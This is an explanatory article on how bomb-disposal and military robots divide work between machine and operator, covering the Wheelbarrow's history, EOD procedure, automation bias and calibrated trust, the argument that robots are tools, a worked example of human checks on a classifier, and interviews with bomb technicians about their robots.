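# Human judgement in the use of military and bomb-disposal robots

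## How bomb-disposal and military robots divide work between machine and person

A bomb-disposal robot is a remote-controlled vehicle that carries cameras, a mechanical arm and tools up to a suspected explosive device while its operator stays at a distance. Armed forces and police use these robots in explosive ordnance disposal (EOD), the work of finding, identifying, making safe and removing explosive devices. Qualified bomb technicians deal with factory-made shells and bombs that failed to explode, and with hand-built improvised explosive devices (IEDs). In nearly all of this work, the robot lets a person see and handle the device from a distance, but the person still decides what it is and what to do about it. Two questions arise both here and in air defence and target-selection software: whether machines could make more of the decisions, and what goes wrong when people rely too heavily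 on a machine's advice or ignore it.

### The Wheelbarrow

The modern bomb-disposal robot began with the British Wheelbarrow of 1972. According to the RAF Museum's *Remotec Wheelbarrow Mk.7*, bomb-disposal teams in Northern Ireland had asked for a vehicle that would let them investigate a suspect device closely without risking the operator's life. The inventor, Lieutenant-Colonel Peter Miller, started with a motorised wheelbarrow he had bought at his local garden centre, according to Gizmodo, and the name stuck after tracks replaced the wheels.

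Its first job was a narrow one, to move car bombs. *The Very First Bomb Disposal Robot*, a short piece on Military.com, describes a hook that went beneath a car so that the team could tow it somewhere safer. IWM's *Packhorse Vehicle Grab*, a silent film of a minute and a half in the Imperial War Museums' collection, shows something very similar: a three-wheeled prototype of 1972 drags a Ford Anglia backwards and places a charge under its chassis. (The catalogue entry does not use the name Wheelbarrow.)

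Teams soon moved from towing car bombs to mounting disruptors on the vehicle, tools that break a device apart before it can function. The operator could then deal with a car bomb where it stood without walking up to it, according to a 2018 article in the security magazine Intersec. Early Wheelbarrows delivered explosive charges about as often as disabling tools, according to Standing Well Back's *Goliath*, a post on a specialist's blog about the history of explosive devices. The blogger also questions whether the invention was purely British. The German army had used a small tracked demolition vehicle called Goliath against Allied armour thirty years earlier, and a 1973 press cutting used the same name for what looks like a Wheelbarrow. The blogger suspects that the Wheelbarrow's designers may have borrowed from the German vehicle, but has found no mention of a link in the official history.

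*The development of the British approach to improvised explosive device disposal* (2015), a Cranfield University thesis, counts more than 56,000 explosive ordnance disposal incidents in Northern Ireland by 2007 and more than 6,300 IEDs rendered safe. Seventeen ammunition technical officers (the British Army's bomb technicians) and three other team members died, most of them in the early 1970s. The thesis puts more weight on a change in thinking than on the Wheelbarrow robot in explaining the later drop in deaths. Each time the army lost someone, it studied what had gone wrong and turned the lessons into principles and rules. The robot and the rules arrived within a few years of each other, so the totals alone cannot show how much safer the robot made the work.

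Buyers abroad saw the machine in much the same way. When New Zealand spent $154,000 on about nine Wheelbarrows, its director of ordnance services, Lieutenant-Colonel J. A. Campbell, told a newspaper in 1978 that the robot was "more like one club in a golf bag" and that a successful operator has to know all the clubs (Mentiplay, *Purchase of robots ‘insurance premium’*).

### What is in service now

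Most current robots are still tracked vehicles with an arm. The L3Harris T7 is one of the larger models. Fletcher (2026) reports in *US Navy, Marines to get L3Harris robots for bomb disposal missions* that the US Navy and Marine Corps ordered 34 of them in January 2026, and the US Air Force had bought 170 in 2021. The T7's arm can lift nearly 300 pounds. The robot has several cameras, can climb stairs, and gives the operator some sense of touch through vibrations in the controls. The British Army replaced its last Wheelbarrows with T7s around 2020.

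The Air Force also bought 333 medium-sized Man Transportable Robotic System Increment II robots for about 1,700 EOD personnel (Kersey, 2021, *New robots help EOD teams do jobs safer, better, faster*). Dragon Runner is smaller still and fits in a backpack. The British Army's *Engineering Equipment* page describes it digging around suspicious objects, picking them up and placing small charges.

Robot dogs are a more recent development. In October 2026 the US Department of Homeland Security announced that it had brought first responders to El Paso, Texas, to assess Cerberus, a four-legged robot with cameras and an arm, built on Boston Dynamics' Spot. The announcement, published by Newsroom America as *DHS Tests Robot Dog and Wireless Networks to Extend First Responders' Reach* (2026), includes no performance figures. Britain has run a robot-dog trial too. Teams also fly small drones, mostly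 to view a site from above before sending anything in on the ground.

The operator's controls have not changed much in kind. AFCEA's *Robots Take the Heat*, an article from the years of the Iraq and Afghanistan wars, describes a control station about the size of a laptop, with a screen for the robot's video and a joystick, knob or panel for steering. The station may connect to the robot by radio, optical fibre or cable. Pioneer's *Keeping Danger at Bay* gives the Wheelbarrow Mk 9 a range of more than a kilometre by radio, 500 metres by fibre and 150 metres by cable. A team may prefer fibre or cable when it is jamming radio signals to stop anyone from setting off the device by remote control.

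### One call-out, step by step

The US Department of the Air Force's *Explosive Ordnance Disposal (EOD) Program* (2025), a manual binding on its EOD units, defines their task as "detect, locate, access, diagnose, render safe, recover, and dispose". Suppose a guard reports a bag with wires showing, left in a storeroom near the gate of an air base. The standard team is three people, including a team leader, and this one has a robot in its truck.

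Air Force EOD teams do not search buildings after bomb threats, so a guard or passer-by usually spots the suspected bomb first, without a robot's help. The team leader then decides how urgent the case is, how far back people must go, and where to set up the control point from which the team will work. The team must also think about where to park. Master Sergeant Ted Bogosh, who managed the US forces' joint robot repair facility, told AFCEA that once opponents had seen how far from an IED the teams stopped, they began to put a second IED at that distance.

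To *locate* the device, the operator drives the robot to the storeroom and looks through its cameras. The technician has to work out from the pictures which object is the hazard, whether there may be another, and what the robot can safely drive past. To gain *access* to the device, the robot can pull a door open or shift a box, but some devices go off when a victim disturbs them, so the technician must first judge whether to open the door or move the box.

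The next step is *diagnosis*, on which every later step depends. A robot can hold a camera close to the bag, and an X-ray shows what is inside, but a person still has to interpret the X-ray. Jay Henze, a former director of the FBI school that trains American civilian bomb technicians, calls X-ray pictures "our bread and butter" in an FBI podcast. The Air Force requires its teams to attempt a positive identification of any ordnance before they carry out any procedure on it. If they fail, they must assume the most hazardous type, filler or features, and condition. The team leader validates a team member's identification, and another member verifies any identification the leader makes.

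To *render safe* is to stop the device from functioning, for instance by separating its essential parts. Here the robot carries the tool to the bag and holds it in position, and the operator sets off the tool from the control point. By then the technician has chosen the tool and decided what consequences the team would accept if the attempt detonates the bag anyway. Such choices can seem strange to outsiders, and Trent Dow, a police detective and bomb technician in Tacoma, Washington, wrote an article for police chiefs and elected leaders who balk at what their bomb squads propose (Dow, in *‘You need to do what?’*). One of the examples is a house in a residential part of Los Angeles that the bomb squad deliberately burned in March 2025 because there were homemade explosives inside. A robot's camera can help establish what is in the house, but people have to decide whether saving the house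 is worth risking a technician's life.

*Recovery* is the removal of what remains. The robot's arm picks up the pieces, while the technician judges whether any of them could still explode and which are worth keeping as evidence. In its standards for IED disposal, the United Nations (2018) puts preserving life first and permits teams to collect components only where doing so does not compromise anyone's safety. Finally, the team *disposes* of the explosive by blowing it up or burning it on the spot, or by taking it to a disposal area. The robot may carry it, but only the team leader on the scene can determine that the response is complete.

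Much of this work follows a checklist, but the United Nations standards start from the position that every IED task is unique and that definitive rules are therefore impossible. They call for procedures that encourage critical thinking, and warn against "templated drills". In this field, *judgement* means deciding what a situation is and what to do about it when rules and data do not settle the matter. The task also changes as bomb-makers adapt. "Every day is a chess match," Bogosh said of Iraq and Afghanistan, where insurgents kept looking for ways to defeat the robots.

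### Remote, semi-remote and manual work

In 1979, the US national bomb technicians' course stressed hand entry, which means taking the device apart by hand. One technician who took the course that year told Police Magazine that the kit was pliers, a knife and a roll of duct tape, plus a flak jacket if you were lucky. The US Air Force now calls hand entry "a last resort" against IEDs. At a conference in 2011, Lieutenant-Colonel Andy Stevens of the UK Defence Academy gave the British principle as "always put a robot into harm's way" (Shephard 2011).

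The United Nations standards set out the usual order of preference. Wherever the situation allows, the team does everything from a distance, typically with a robot. Where that is impossible, the technician works semi-remotely. *Mechanical Equipment in IED Clearance* (Lodhammar and Wilkinson, 2021) describes how this is done in Iraq. A technician goes up to the device, attaches tools by hand, withdraws, and then operates them from a distance, normally by pulling a rope. Manual work, with the technician beside the device as its state changes, is permissible only when there is no other option. To limit the harm if something goes wrong, only one person may be in the danger area during any part of the procedure, and that person spends as little time there as possible.

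Guidance for humanitarian clearance is stricter. The *IED Clearance Good Practice Guide*, from the Geneva International Centre for Humanitarian Demining (GICHD), says technicians should not neutralise devices manually at all. The difference probably comes from the setting. The UN wrote its standards for places where fighting or hostile groups may still be near and a convoy may have to get through, while a clearance team in a quiet field can usually wait for a better method.

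The guide distinguishes a manual *action* from a manual *approach*. In a manual action, a technician close to the device physically changes it, which gives it a chance to function. A manual approach is only the walk from the control point towards the device. A ban on manual actions therefore still leaves technicians making many approaches, because someone has to attach the rope.

Technicians sometimes also make what they call the long walk, approaching a bomb in person, because no usable robot is available. After Islamic State's occupation of parts of Iraq, the government barred commercial clearance companies from importing or using explosives, and rubble covered many of the sites. Lodhammar and Wilkinson report that costly robots were not viable there, and semi-remote work with ropes became the norm. Technicians may also approach in person when delay is the greater danger. The FBI trains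 experienced technicians for attacks in which there may be gunfire and wounded people near a bomb, and tells them that they will have to work faster and set different priorities. The Air Force similarly says that commanders should limit the risk to EOD personnel unless the threat to civilians clearly justifies it.

A technician who walks up to a device in a bomb suit is in a poor state to think. The suit weighs close to 100 pounds and dulls hearing and sight, and the wearer's breathing and heart rate rise. The GICHD guide therefore tells technicians to plan at the control point and never beside the device. This is sound advice, but an instructor at the FBI school points out that technicians still have to make technical decisions at the device, in the suit. Besides keeping the technician out of the blast, a robot lets them sit and look at the device for as long as necessary.

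Distance is only one way of protecting people, and experience in Iraq suggests that the usual order need not always apply. The UN Mine Action Service, where Lodhammar and Wilkinson worked, began to clear IEDs with armoured excavators and front-end loaders, with the driver in the cab, perhaps eight metres from the device. Some senior specialists argued publicly that such machines could not and should not do this work, and expected many accidental detonations. One partner organisation cleared 3,501 IEDs mechanically between July 2018 and September 2021 and had five partial detonations, about one in 700, with no casualties. The drivers were not fully trained bomb technicians, but they had learned to recognise devices and their components well enough for the job.

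These figures come from people assessing their own programme, and they cover favourable conditions. Nearly all the devices were victim-operated ones left over from earlier fighting, no attacker was nearby, and nobody needed the parts as evidence. Results might have been different for heavy metal-cased charges, a limitation noted in the article. Even so, the records showed that experienced specialists were wrong about whether the machines would keep setting bombs off, so expert judgement needs to be checked against results.

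### Remote control, autonomy and advice

Nearly all bomb-disposal and military robots so far have worked by *teleoperation*, or direct remote control. The robot moves only as the operator commands and stops if the operator lets go of the joystick. The *operator* is whoever controls or supervises the machine while it is in use, often the technician or a teammate.

An operator who drives a robot through a camera loses much of their *situation awareness*, which is knowing what is around the robot, what it means and what is likely to happen next. Suppose a thin line lies across the storeroom floor. The operator has to notice it on the screen, realise that it may be a tripwire, and foresee that the robot's left track will catch it on the next turn. Someone standing in the doorway would have a wider view and a better sense of depth, but would be in danger from the bomb.

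*Autonomy* is a machine's capacity to carry out all or part of a task without step-by-step commands. It is a property of particular functions more than of whole robots. The Wheelbarrow Mk 9 has a very small degree of autonomy in moving its arm to pre-set positions, because the operator chooses a position and the machine works out how to move the joints. A robot has more autonomy if it can climb a staircase by itself after the operator has pointed to the top, or find a door handle and turn it.

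Product descriptions are unclear about how much a robot does by itself. "Can climb stairs" may mean that the robot controls the climb, or only that its tracks grip the steps while a person steers. In Kersey's report, airmen are driving the new medium robot as they learn how it handles stairs and doors. Bogosh said that some of the robots in Iraq and Afghanistan could perform some actions autonomously, but that all of them required an operator. Bogosh declined to say how autonomous they were because the enemy might read the answer.

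A machine can also contribute without moving anything. A *decision-support system* is software that recommends an identification or an action for a person to accept or reject. For example, a program might examine the robot's pictures of a half-buried shell and label it a harmless practice round. The program does not control the robot, but it may affect what happens next more than automatic stair-climbing does, because it influences the diagnosis, which guides the choice of procedure.

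People can trust such advice too much or too little. *Automation bias* is relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. If the shell is live and the technician treats it as a practice round because the program labelled it one, that is an *error of commission*, which means acting on wrong advice. If the program misses a second shell in the same picture and the technician doesn't look for one because there was no alert, that is an *error of omission*. *Algorithm aversion* is rejecting a machine's advice even though it is at least as good as the alternative, as when a technician sees the program make one silly mistake and then dismisses its correct warnings.

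Researchers usually propose *calibrated trust* as the remedy, meaning trust that rises and falls with how reliable the machine is in the conditions at hand. Suppose the program correctly names 95 of every 100 clean shells in good light, but only 60 of every 100 that are rusty and caked in mud. A technician with calibrated trust gives its answer considerable weight in the first setting and treats it as little more than a hint in the second. This is difficult because the technician must know both figures and recognise which setting the shell in front of the camera belongs to. The harm a mistake could do matters separately from trust, so even at 95 in 100, nobody should pick up a shell based on the program's answer alone.

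A *weapon that can select targets* does more than advise its operator. It uses sensors and software to pick out what to attack and can then fire without a new human command for each target. The standard example is an air-defence battery in automatic mode, which classes an object on radar as an incoming missile and launches an interceptor unless the operator stops it. In another mode, the same battery may only recommend the launch and wait for approval, which makes it a decision-support system. In either mode, the operator can make the same mistakes as a bomb technician looking at a labelled photograph, but may have only seconds to notice them, while a technician at a control point can often send the robot back for another look.

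## The argument that a robot is a tool, and the objections to it

Technicians in Iraq talked about their robots much as Campbell did about the Wheelbarrow in 1978. Brian Castner, a former US Air Force bomb technician, recalls in a 2015 Vice film that the novelty wore off and the robot became "just another tool in your toolbox". Officers and officials have extended this idea, arguing that a robot increases a technician's reach and takes people out of danger, but that the technician must still decide what a device is, what its maker intended and which risk to accept. Because the results depend on the person using the robot, they argue, armed forces and police must put money and time into people as well as machines.

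### The argument step by step

Hardly anyone disputes that robots take people out of danger. The bomb squad in Spokane, Washington, has the mantra "start remote, stay remote", according to The Spokesman-Review, and Castner's team had a rule that nobody stepped anywhere the robot had not already been. Distance also helps when a detonation goes as planned. iHLS's *A New Robot Makes Explosives No Longer Stand a Chance*, a trade-press article, points to research on blast pressure suggesting that even controlled detonations can cumulatively harm people who work near them.

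Drones extend the reach further. The US Department of War's *From Backpacks to Bird's-Eye* describes a race at Hurlburt Field, Florida, in which a drone was filming a simulated casualty before a ground robot had covered half the distance. A drone also fits in a backpack, so a team on foot can send it towards a hazard that someone might otherwise have to approach. One of the airmen points out that a drone cannot yet pull a battery off a device or turn anything over.

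Seeing a device is different from knowing what it is or whether a place is safe. Castner describes checking a road with the robot, declaring it clear, driving away and seeing a detonation in the rear-view mirror. The team went back to collect the remains of American soldiers and of a suicide bomber, so the attacker may have arrived after the check. The team had inferred that a patrol could safely use the road from the robot's view of one stretch of it at one moment.

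*Human-Machine Teaming*, an essay from the NATO-accredited EOD Centre of Excellence, applies the same reasoning to software. The writer expects machines to propose hypotheses about a device, but holds that human operators "must retain the final decision" so that nobody overlooks a rare or worst-case possibility. This is one person's opinion, and the essay offers no data for it. The iHLS article similarly says that human judgement is "still required at every stage". As "still" suggests, this could change. Today's robots leave the diagnosis to people because engineers have not yet built ones that can do it reliably.

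Evidence could refute the claim that results depend on the person. If the claim is true, the same robot should do noticeably better in skilled hands than in unskilled ones, and better machines should not close the gap. "The person" also has to include, besides the operator, the people who chose the robot, wrote the procedure and decided how many weeks of training to pay for. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, trace over-reliance on machines to three levels: the user, the technical design and the organisation. They conclude that managing the human side deserves as much attention as managing the machine.

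Proponents give several reasons for spending on people. Dow, the Tacoma detective, tells police leaders to choose bomb technicians they trust to make hard decisions, and to go out on the range with them before a crisis. A writer in the US Army War College's journal War Room warns that EOD experience is finite once a war begins, and that an army cannot mass-produce EOD soldiers. A factory can replace a robot much faster. In *What Must a Soldier Still Know?*, Reid (2026) argues that soldiers across the US Army must keep the knowledge to fight when their systems are "wrong, unavailable, or insufficient". Reid wants commanders to draw a "competence line", sorting tasks into those machines should take over, those people and machines should share, and those soldiers must be able to do unaided.

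That is more useful than a general call for training, because a commander can test soldiers against it. It is no guide to dividing a budget, though. A squad with one worn-out robot and excellent technicians may gain more from a second robot than from another course.

### Who answers for the outcome

Proponents often add that only a person can answer for what happens, whether or not people are more accurate than machines. A commander can question, retrain or discipline a technician who misjudged a device. Engineers can inspect and repair a robot, but nobody can hold it to account. The editors of the Modern War Institute's *Modern War Journal* (2026) write, "Autonomy absent accountability erodes trust", and they regard trust as the foundation of the military profession.

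It is easy to draw too much from this. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, gives the example of F/A-18 pilots on US aircraft carriers, who keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch. The flight computer sets the angle of the aircraft better than they can, and manual corrections make a crash more likely. The flight manual tells the pilot to "remain out of the loop" while monitoring the launch closely. The pilot is still responsible. Responsibility, then, does not require a person to perform a task or approve each step of it, but someone must answer for the decision to hand it over. Kahn expects armed forces to assign that responsibility by rule, as they already do when a ship runs aground. (What the law demands when a robot can use force is a further question.)

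Having someone to blame is also not enough, because it is only fair to hold people responsible for a decision if they had the time, information and authority to decide otherwise. Kahn and her co-authors recount the British Post Office scandal, in which a faulty accounting system led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters. People who thought the system was infallible found it easier to believe that hundreds of sub-postmasters were thieves than that the software was faulty. A technician who approved a program's wrong label in ten seconds could also be blamed unfairly, if a commander had set the pace and a procurement office had picked the program.

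### What automation does to the person in charge

The theory behind the argument comes mostly from research on factories and cockpits. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, studied the operators of industrial plants. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), she observed that designers who think operators are unreliable try to remove them, but still leave them the tasks the designers cannot work out how to automate. Those tasks tend to be difficult, and automation takes away the easy work on which operators would have practised.

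When something goes wrong in a plant that has run itself for months, the operator has to take over a job that demands more skill than usual, though their skill has been fading from lack of practice. Knowledge fades too, because people recall best what they use often. The operator also lacks a feel for the current state of the plant. Manual operators sometimes came in a quarter or half an hour before their shift to get it. Bainbridge reported a worry that automated plants depended on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that the next operators would never have those skills.

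Even a highly motivated person monitoring a machine cannot keep effective visual attention on its display for more than about half an hour if almost nothing happens there. Bainbridge saw a worse problem when a plant uses a computer because human judgement is not good enough for the decision. The person supervising the computer then has no sound basis for accepting one of its decisions and rejecting another, which makes supervision "an impossible task". Bainbridge's "final irony" is that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators so rarely get to practise.

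This supports the case for spending on people, but it applies only loosely to today's bomb-disposal robots. A technician who drives a robot by joystick is already in control, and a call-out doesn't involve monitoring a dial through a night shift. The ironies would apply more strongly if software took over recognition. Technicians who let a program identify the common shells for several years would get less practice at identification, but they would still have to identify the unusual shells that the program couldn't.

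In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley separated four things that people do with automation. *Use* is choosing to switch it on or off. *Misuse* is relying on it too much, which includes automation bias. *Disuse* is neglecting it or using it too little, as people with algorithm aversion do. *Abuse* is when designers or managers automate a function without proper regard for the effect on human performance, so that the operator's role is a by-product. Abuse can cause misuse and disuse. If managers install an alarm that keeps going off for no reason, operators are likely to ignore it. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues, 2001), written for the US Army Research Laboratory, addresses the finding that operators often under-use automated aids and also often over-rely on them. Trying to correct only one of these faults could therefore make the other worse.

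Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, explain much of this through trust, which they define as the attitude that an agent will help achieve someone's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. They distinguish this attitude from reliance, which is a behaviour. An operator may trust a machine but not rely on it because there is no time to switch it on. Trusting a machine beyond its capabilities leads to misuse. Lee and See cite the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew let a faulty navigation system take it off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. Too little trust leads to disuse, as when operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers.

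Besides the right average level of trust, Lee and See ask for *resolution*, meaning that trust changes as much as the machine's capability does. A technician's trust in the shell-naming program has poor resolution if it is almost as high for muddy shells as for clean ones, although the program is far less accurate on muddy ones. *Functional specificity* means trusting each function separately. A robot's flawless stair-climbing is no evidence that it can recognise a fuze.

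The usual remedies can also backfire. In *The ironies of 'human factors'*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) apply Bainbridge's term to the training, procedures and design that specialists use to fix such problems. They use "irony" to mean a solution that makes the problem bigger. Bainbridge had already noticed one case, in which managers train operators to follow instructions and then put them in the plant to supply intelligence. An EOD school would make the same mistake if it drilled its students until they stopped thinking.

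### Machines that select their own actions

A hammer does nothing until somebody swings it, and some of the newer military machines are not like that. The drones at Hurlburt Field can identify and track targets, hold position and steer around obstacles with little input. In British trials of bomb-disposal robots, according to ASDNews' *New Robots Lead the Way in Bomb Disposal Innovation* (2025), robots opened and closed doors autonomously, climbed stairs, inspected IEDs and fired disruptors at them. (The announcement uses "autonomously" only of the doors, so a person may well have aimed and fired.)

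Nichols (2026) argues in *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It* that "tool" has become the wrong word for AI agents, which are programs that plan and carry out a series of steps towards a goal. Nichols wants commanders to treat these agents as subordinates by testing them on real missions, giving them an intent, and letting them work when nobody can reach them. The evidence is thin, since Nichols's own agents are a hobby project to find underpriced computer hardware.

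Nichols does have a good point about testing. In task results from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed a 30-hour robotics task six times out of six, but failed twice at a ten-second task that a model three years older had solved. A sergeant who can strip an engine can probably change a tyre, but it isn't safe to make that kind of assumption about these machines, so users have to learn what each one can do task by task.

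The best reply is that a robot can be a tool without being passive, because somebody still decides where to send it, what it may do there and when it must stop. Nichols, who advocates treating the machines as subordinates, agrees with those who call them tools about who is responsible. Nichols writes that an agent, unlike a person, does not become answerable by being given a position, so commanders must own every authority and risk.

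Autonomy does change when people use their judgement. A technician operating a robot remotely can change their mind as each picture comes in, but when a machine selects its own actions, whoever tested it and set its limits has done much of the deciding before it sets off. The tool comparison also suggests that users understand how the machine behaves. They don't have to work out how far to trust a hammer, but Lee and See studied trust because automation was going beyond "a simple tool" with clearly defined behaviour.

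### People also make mistakes

Another objection is that the argument compares a fallible machine with an ideal technician. Real technicians get tired and misread X-rays, and the specialists who predicted many accidental detonations from armoured excavators in Iraq were wrong. Some people in EOD expect machines to do better, and EOD COE's *A Safer EOD Future Powered by TECH* forecasts that AI will identify explosive devices "with unprecedented accuracy". No measurement supports that forecast, but it is not absurd. Bainbridge accepted in 1983 that if people can fully specify a decision, a computer will make it faster and weigh more factors.

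A flight computer can outperform a pilot during a catapult launch because every launch has the same goal, the physics is well understood, and nobody is trying to fool the computer. Recognising a factory-made shell is partly similar, since thousands of identical ones exist, although rust and mud alter them. Recognising an IED is much less similar, because its maker can study what the machine detects.

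*The Triage Trap* (Talbert, 2026) describes an exercise that illustrates this difference. Talbert, a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist, was on the team playing the enemy. The team's AI system was monitoring hotel surveillance cameras and lost a man who left by a side exit with his head down and in a simple disguise. It had ranked that camera's pictures below better matches from elsewhere. After data from another sensor suggested that the man had gone, an analyst rewound the video and recognised him by his uneven walk. Talbert calls this an illustration rather than proof, which is fair because it is a single incident and the analyst's success also depended on the second sensor. It does show how a person can use a clue that nobody had programmed the software to weigh.

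The objection therefore holds for some tasks but not others. Where the machine is more accurate than the person, leaving the decision to a human is not enough by itself to make the system safer. Adding a person helps only if the person and the machine together make fewer mistakes than the machine alone.

### The arithmetic of checking a machine

Suppose a team has to sort 1,000 old munitions, of which 50 are live. The figures are invented. A classifier, a program that puts each item into a category, labels them "live" or "safe" and wrongly labels 2 of the live ones "safe". A technician working alone would miss 10% of the live ones, or 5, so the classifier does better. If the technician and the classifier work together, the result depends on how the technician behaves.

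| Who decides | Live items missed, on average |
|---|---|
| Technician alone | 5 |
| Classifier alone | 2 |
| Classifier, then a technician who checks every "safe" label independently | 0.2 |
| Classifier, then a technician who defers to it 80% of the time | 1.64 |
| Classifier, then an independent technician who also wrongly overrules 5% of its correct "live" labels | 2.6 |

The independent technician examines the 2 live items that the classifier called safe and misses 10% of them, or 0.2 per batch of 1,000. That is one missed item in every five batches, where the classifier alone would miss ten. The second-best technician in the table accepts the label in 80% of cases, and so misses 1.6 of the 2 items without properly examining them. This technician examines the remaining 0.4 and misses a tenth of that, 0.04, for a total of 1.64. The second-best technician therefore catches 0.36 live items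 per batch, a fifth of the 1.8 that the independent technician catches.

In the last row, the technician checks the "safe" labels just as well but also second-guesses the "live" ones. The classifier correctly labelled 48 items live. If the technician wrongly overrules 5% of those labels, 2.4 live items go to the safe pile, which is more than the classifier missed alone. The 0.2 missed items from before bring the total to 2.6. With these numbers, the technician does more harm than good if they wrongly overrule more than 3.75% of the correct "live" labels.

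Parasuraman and Riley identify a common reason why competent people overrule warnings. Designers often set an alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the danger is. Suppose the classifier also calls 10% of the 950 harmless items live. It then gives 95 false alarms and 48 correct warnings, so about two warnings in three are wrong. A technician who has just dismissed several in a row will find it easy to dismiss the next one.

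A team could respond with a one-way rule that lets the technician change "safe" to "live" freely but requires a second check before changing "live" to "safe". If nobody overturned a warning, the misses would stay at 0.2, but the team would treat at least 143 items as live when only about 48 are. The US Air Force already takes a similar approach by requiring its teams to assume that anything they cannot identify is the most hazardous type.

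The 0.2 is also optimistic, because it holds only if the technician's mistakes are unrelated to the classifier's. The 2 items the program got wrong are probably rusty, broken ones that people also get wrong. If the technician would miss half of such items, 1 remains. A human check helps only if it is independent and competent. It also takes time. Bainbridge cites a 1980 study in which computer assistance made overall performance worse, because operators still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their work.

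### When the person only approves

The technician who defers 80% of the time is hypothetical, but experimenters have measured real rates of deference. Talbert describes the extreme case, someone who merely confirms a program's output, as "structurally present but functionally absent". At a hearing in Washington in September 2026, critics of AI targeting warned that it may move faster than people can authenticate its results (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Kahn thinks that a "human in the loop" can give a false sense of security. These objections count against one popular version of the tool argument, in which a machine is safe as long as a person presses the last button.

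The table assumes that the technician sees all 1,000 items. Talbert also describes a failure that it leaves out, the triage trap, in which software filters the possibilities first and shows the commander a single target. The commander cannot weigh the alternatives because they never appear on the screen. A bomb technician would be in the same trap if a program enlarged the one shell it had recognised and cropped out the wire beside it. Doubting the label would not help much, because the technician would still need to see the whole image. Talbert therefore wants military doctrine to specify when software must show competing explanations and its own uncertainty.

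The reply to this objection is that an organisation can make the check a real one if it is willing to commit the resources. Talbert suggests that the person who finds a target should not authorise the strike, and that the authoriser should first state in one sentence why the target meets the criteria now. Questioning a target should take no more clicks than approving it. Talbert would also hide the program's confidence score until the analyst has recorded an initial judgement. This seems too weak, because the analyst would already have seen the recommendation. A bomb technician who wrote down their own identification before seeing any label would judge more independently.

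Talbert admits that these measures take staff and time, and that people under pressure will follow some of them without thinking. They can easily copy a one-sentence reason from the previous case, for example. Bomb technicians usually have time for the delay, but Talbert accepts that some safeguards must be relaxed in missile defence. Bainbridge was stricter about industrial plants that can fail within seconds. She argued that their designers must provide a reliable automatic response, whatever the expense, and that nobody should build such a plant if this is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

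## Interviews with bomb technicians about their robots

Bomb technicians also argue that robots are tools, and they have more at stake than officials do. For *The Quiet Professional*, a doctoral dissertation at the University of Washington, Carpenter (2013) interviewed 23 US military explosive ordnance disposal (EOD) personnel about the robots they worked with every day. News stories at the time had described soldiers bonding with their robots, and Carpenter wanted to know, among other things, whether such feelings could affect an operator's decisions.

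### How Carpenter did the study

Carpenter recruited participants between March and August 2011 through Facebook and LinkedIn, emails to ordnance companies, and fliers in veterans' hospitals and in coffeehouses near bases. Volunteers had to have trained with robots and used them in the field with the US military, and experience with drones alone did not count. The advertisements did not ask for bomb technicians, but the first volunteers came through a contact in the local EOD community and led her to others, so all the participants worked in EOD.

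Carpenter interviewed 22 men and one woman, aged 22 to 49, with an average of 13 years' service. Fifteen were in the Army. She met nine in coffee shops and talked to the other 14 over Skype, for about an hour each. They first filled in a short questionnaire on their background, then talked for some 40 minutes. The conversation was built around twelve questions, such as how the team divided tasks with the robot and how people felt about the robot they had worked with longest. She asked everyone "what is a robot?" at the start and again at the end, in case the answer changed.

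Carpenter and a fellow doctoral student then coded the transcripts, attaching short labels to the answers so that they could compare similar passages. They began with 38 labels based on earlier research, worked through every transcript separately, and revised the labels after comparing notes. In two further rounds they grouped the labels into categories and the categories into themes. Two serving EOD technicians read the findings. One of them, Jeremy (all names are pseudonyms), asked Carpenter to soften his own remark that you "always" have problems with robots.

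She stopped after 23 interviews because the later ones added nothing new. When participants recruit one another, this is weaker evidence that she had heard the full range of views, because people tend to suggest colleagues who resemble them.

### A tool with a name

Every participant defined a robot as a tool, a device, a machine or something mechanical. Some added that a robot is only as good as its operator. David, a 22-year-old Army sergeant, said that the best robot in the world is "pretty much obsolete" without a trained person at the controls. These technicians are in a position to know whether results depend on the operator, but their view is still an opinion.

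Many of the same people gave their robots names, though Carpenter gives no count. Brady's team had a TALON, a small tracked robot, that they called Elly. He would coax it with "C'mon honey" while it pulled a device apart. Wade called his Fido because he looked after it like a dog. An operator named Edison wrote "Ed" on his robot's arm. Connor's team spent five or six nights a week sleeping in their truck with the robot in the aisle, and the youngest of them named it Danielle so he would have a woman to cuddle. After a bomb destroyed Danielle, the team voted on names for later robots, usually those of film stars or musicians. Jed, a Navy senior chief, had led a young team that named its robots and an older one that never got round to it.

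Other technicians identified with their robots. David called the robot an extension of his hands. Simon, a Marine, said half-jokingly that you could tell an operator's attitudes from the way the robot worked. Jed's ideal robot would be a "full human avatar" with all of his abilities but without his body's limits.

Carpenter uses the term Robot Accommodation Dilemma to describe how technicians know that the robot is a machine, rely on it and lose patience with it, yet sometimes treat it as something more. "Dilemma" may be too strong a word, because by her own account people named their robots knowingly and with a good deal of humour. In *The Professor of Robot Love*, an interview with the Center for the Study of the Drone, Carpenter said that the technicians had shown "very normal emotions and reactions" to machines they worked with daily.

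Participants talked quite differently about their human teammates. Without prompting, they described arguing over a plan before anyone touched the device, and deferring to whoever knew that class of ordnance best. Leon, in the Navy, said that everyone has "a major and a minor". When one of Jed's teams came back, the people who had stayed behind questioned them about what else they could have done. Carpenter found hardly any of this in what participants said about working with robots. People worked out together what the robot's pictures meant. A technician working alone with a program's label, as in the last section's arithmetic, would lack that check from teammates.

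### When a bomb destroyed the robot

Jed said that when he lost a robot, he was angry that somebody had blown it up, partly because he was now "one step closer to having to get out of the truck". He was also a little sad, and glad that it was the robot and not the team. "Poor little fella," he added. Ben, in the Air Force, felt some loss too, though far less than he would for a wounded friend. A colleague of his lost a robot to an IED in Iraq and the next day found a sign outside with his name on it and the words "Why did you kill me? Why?"

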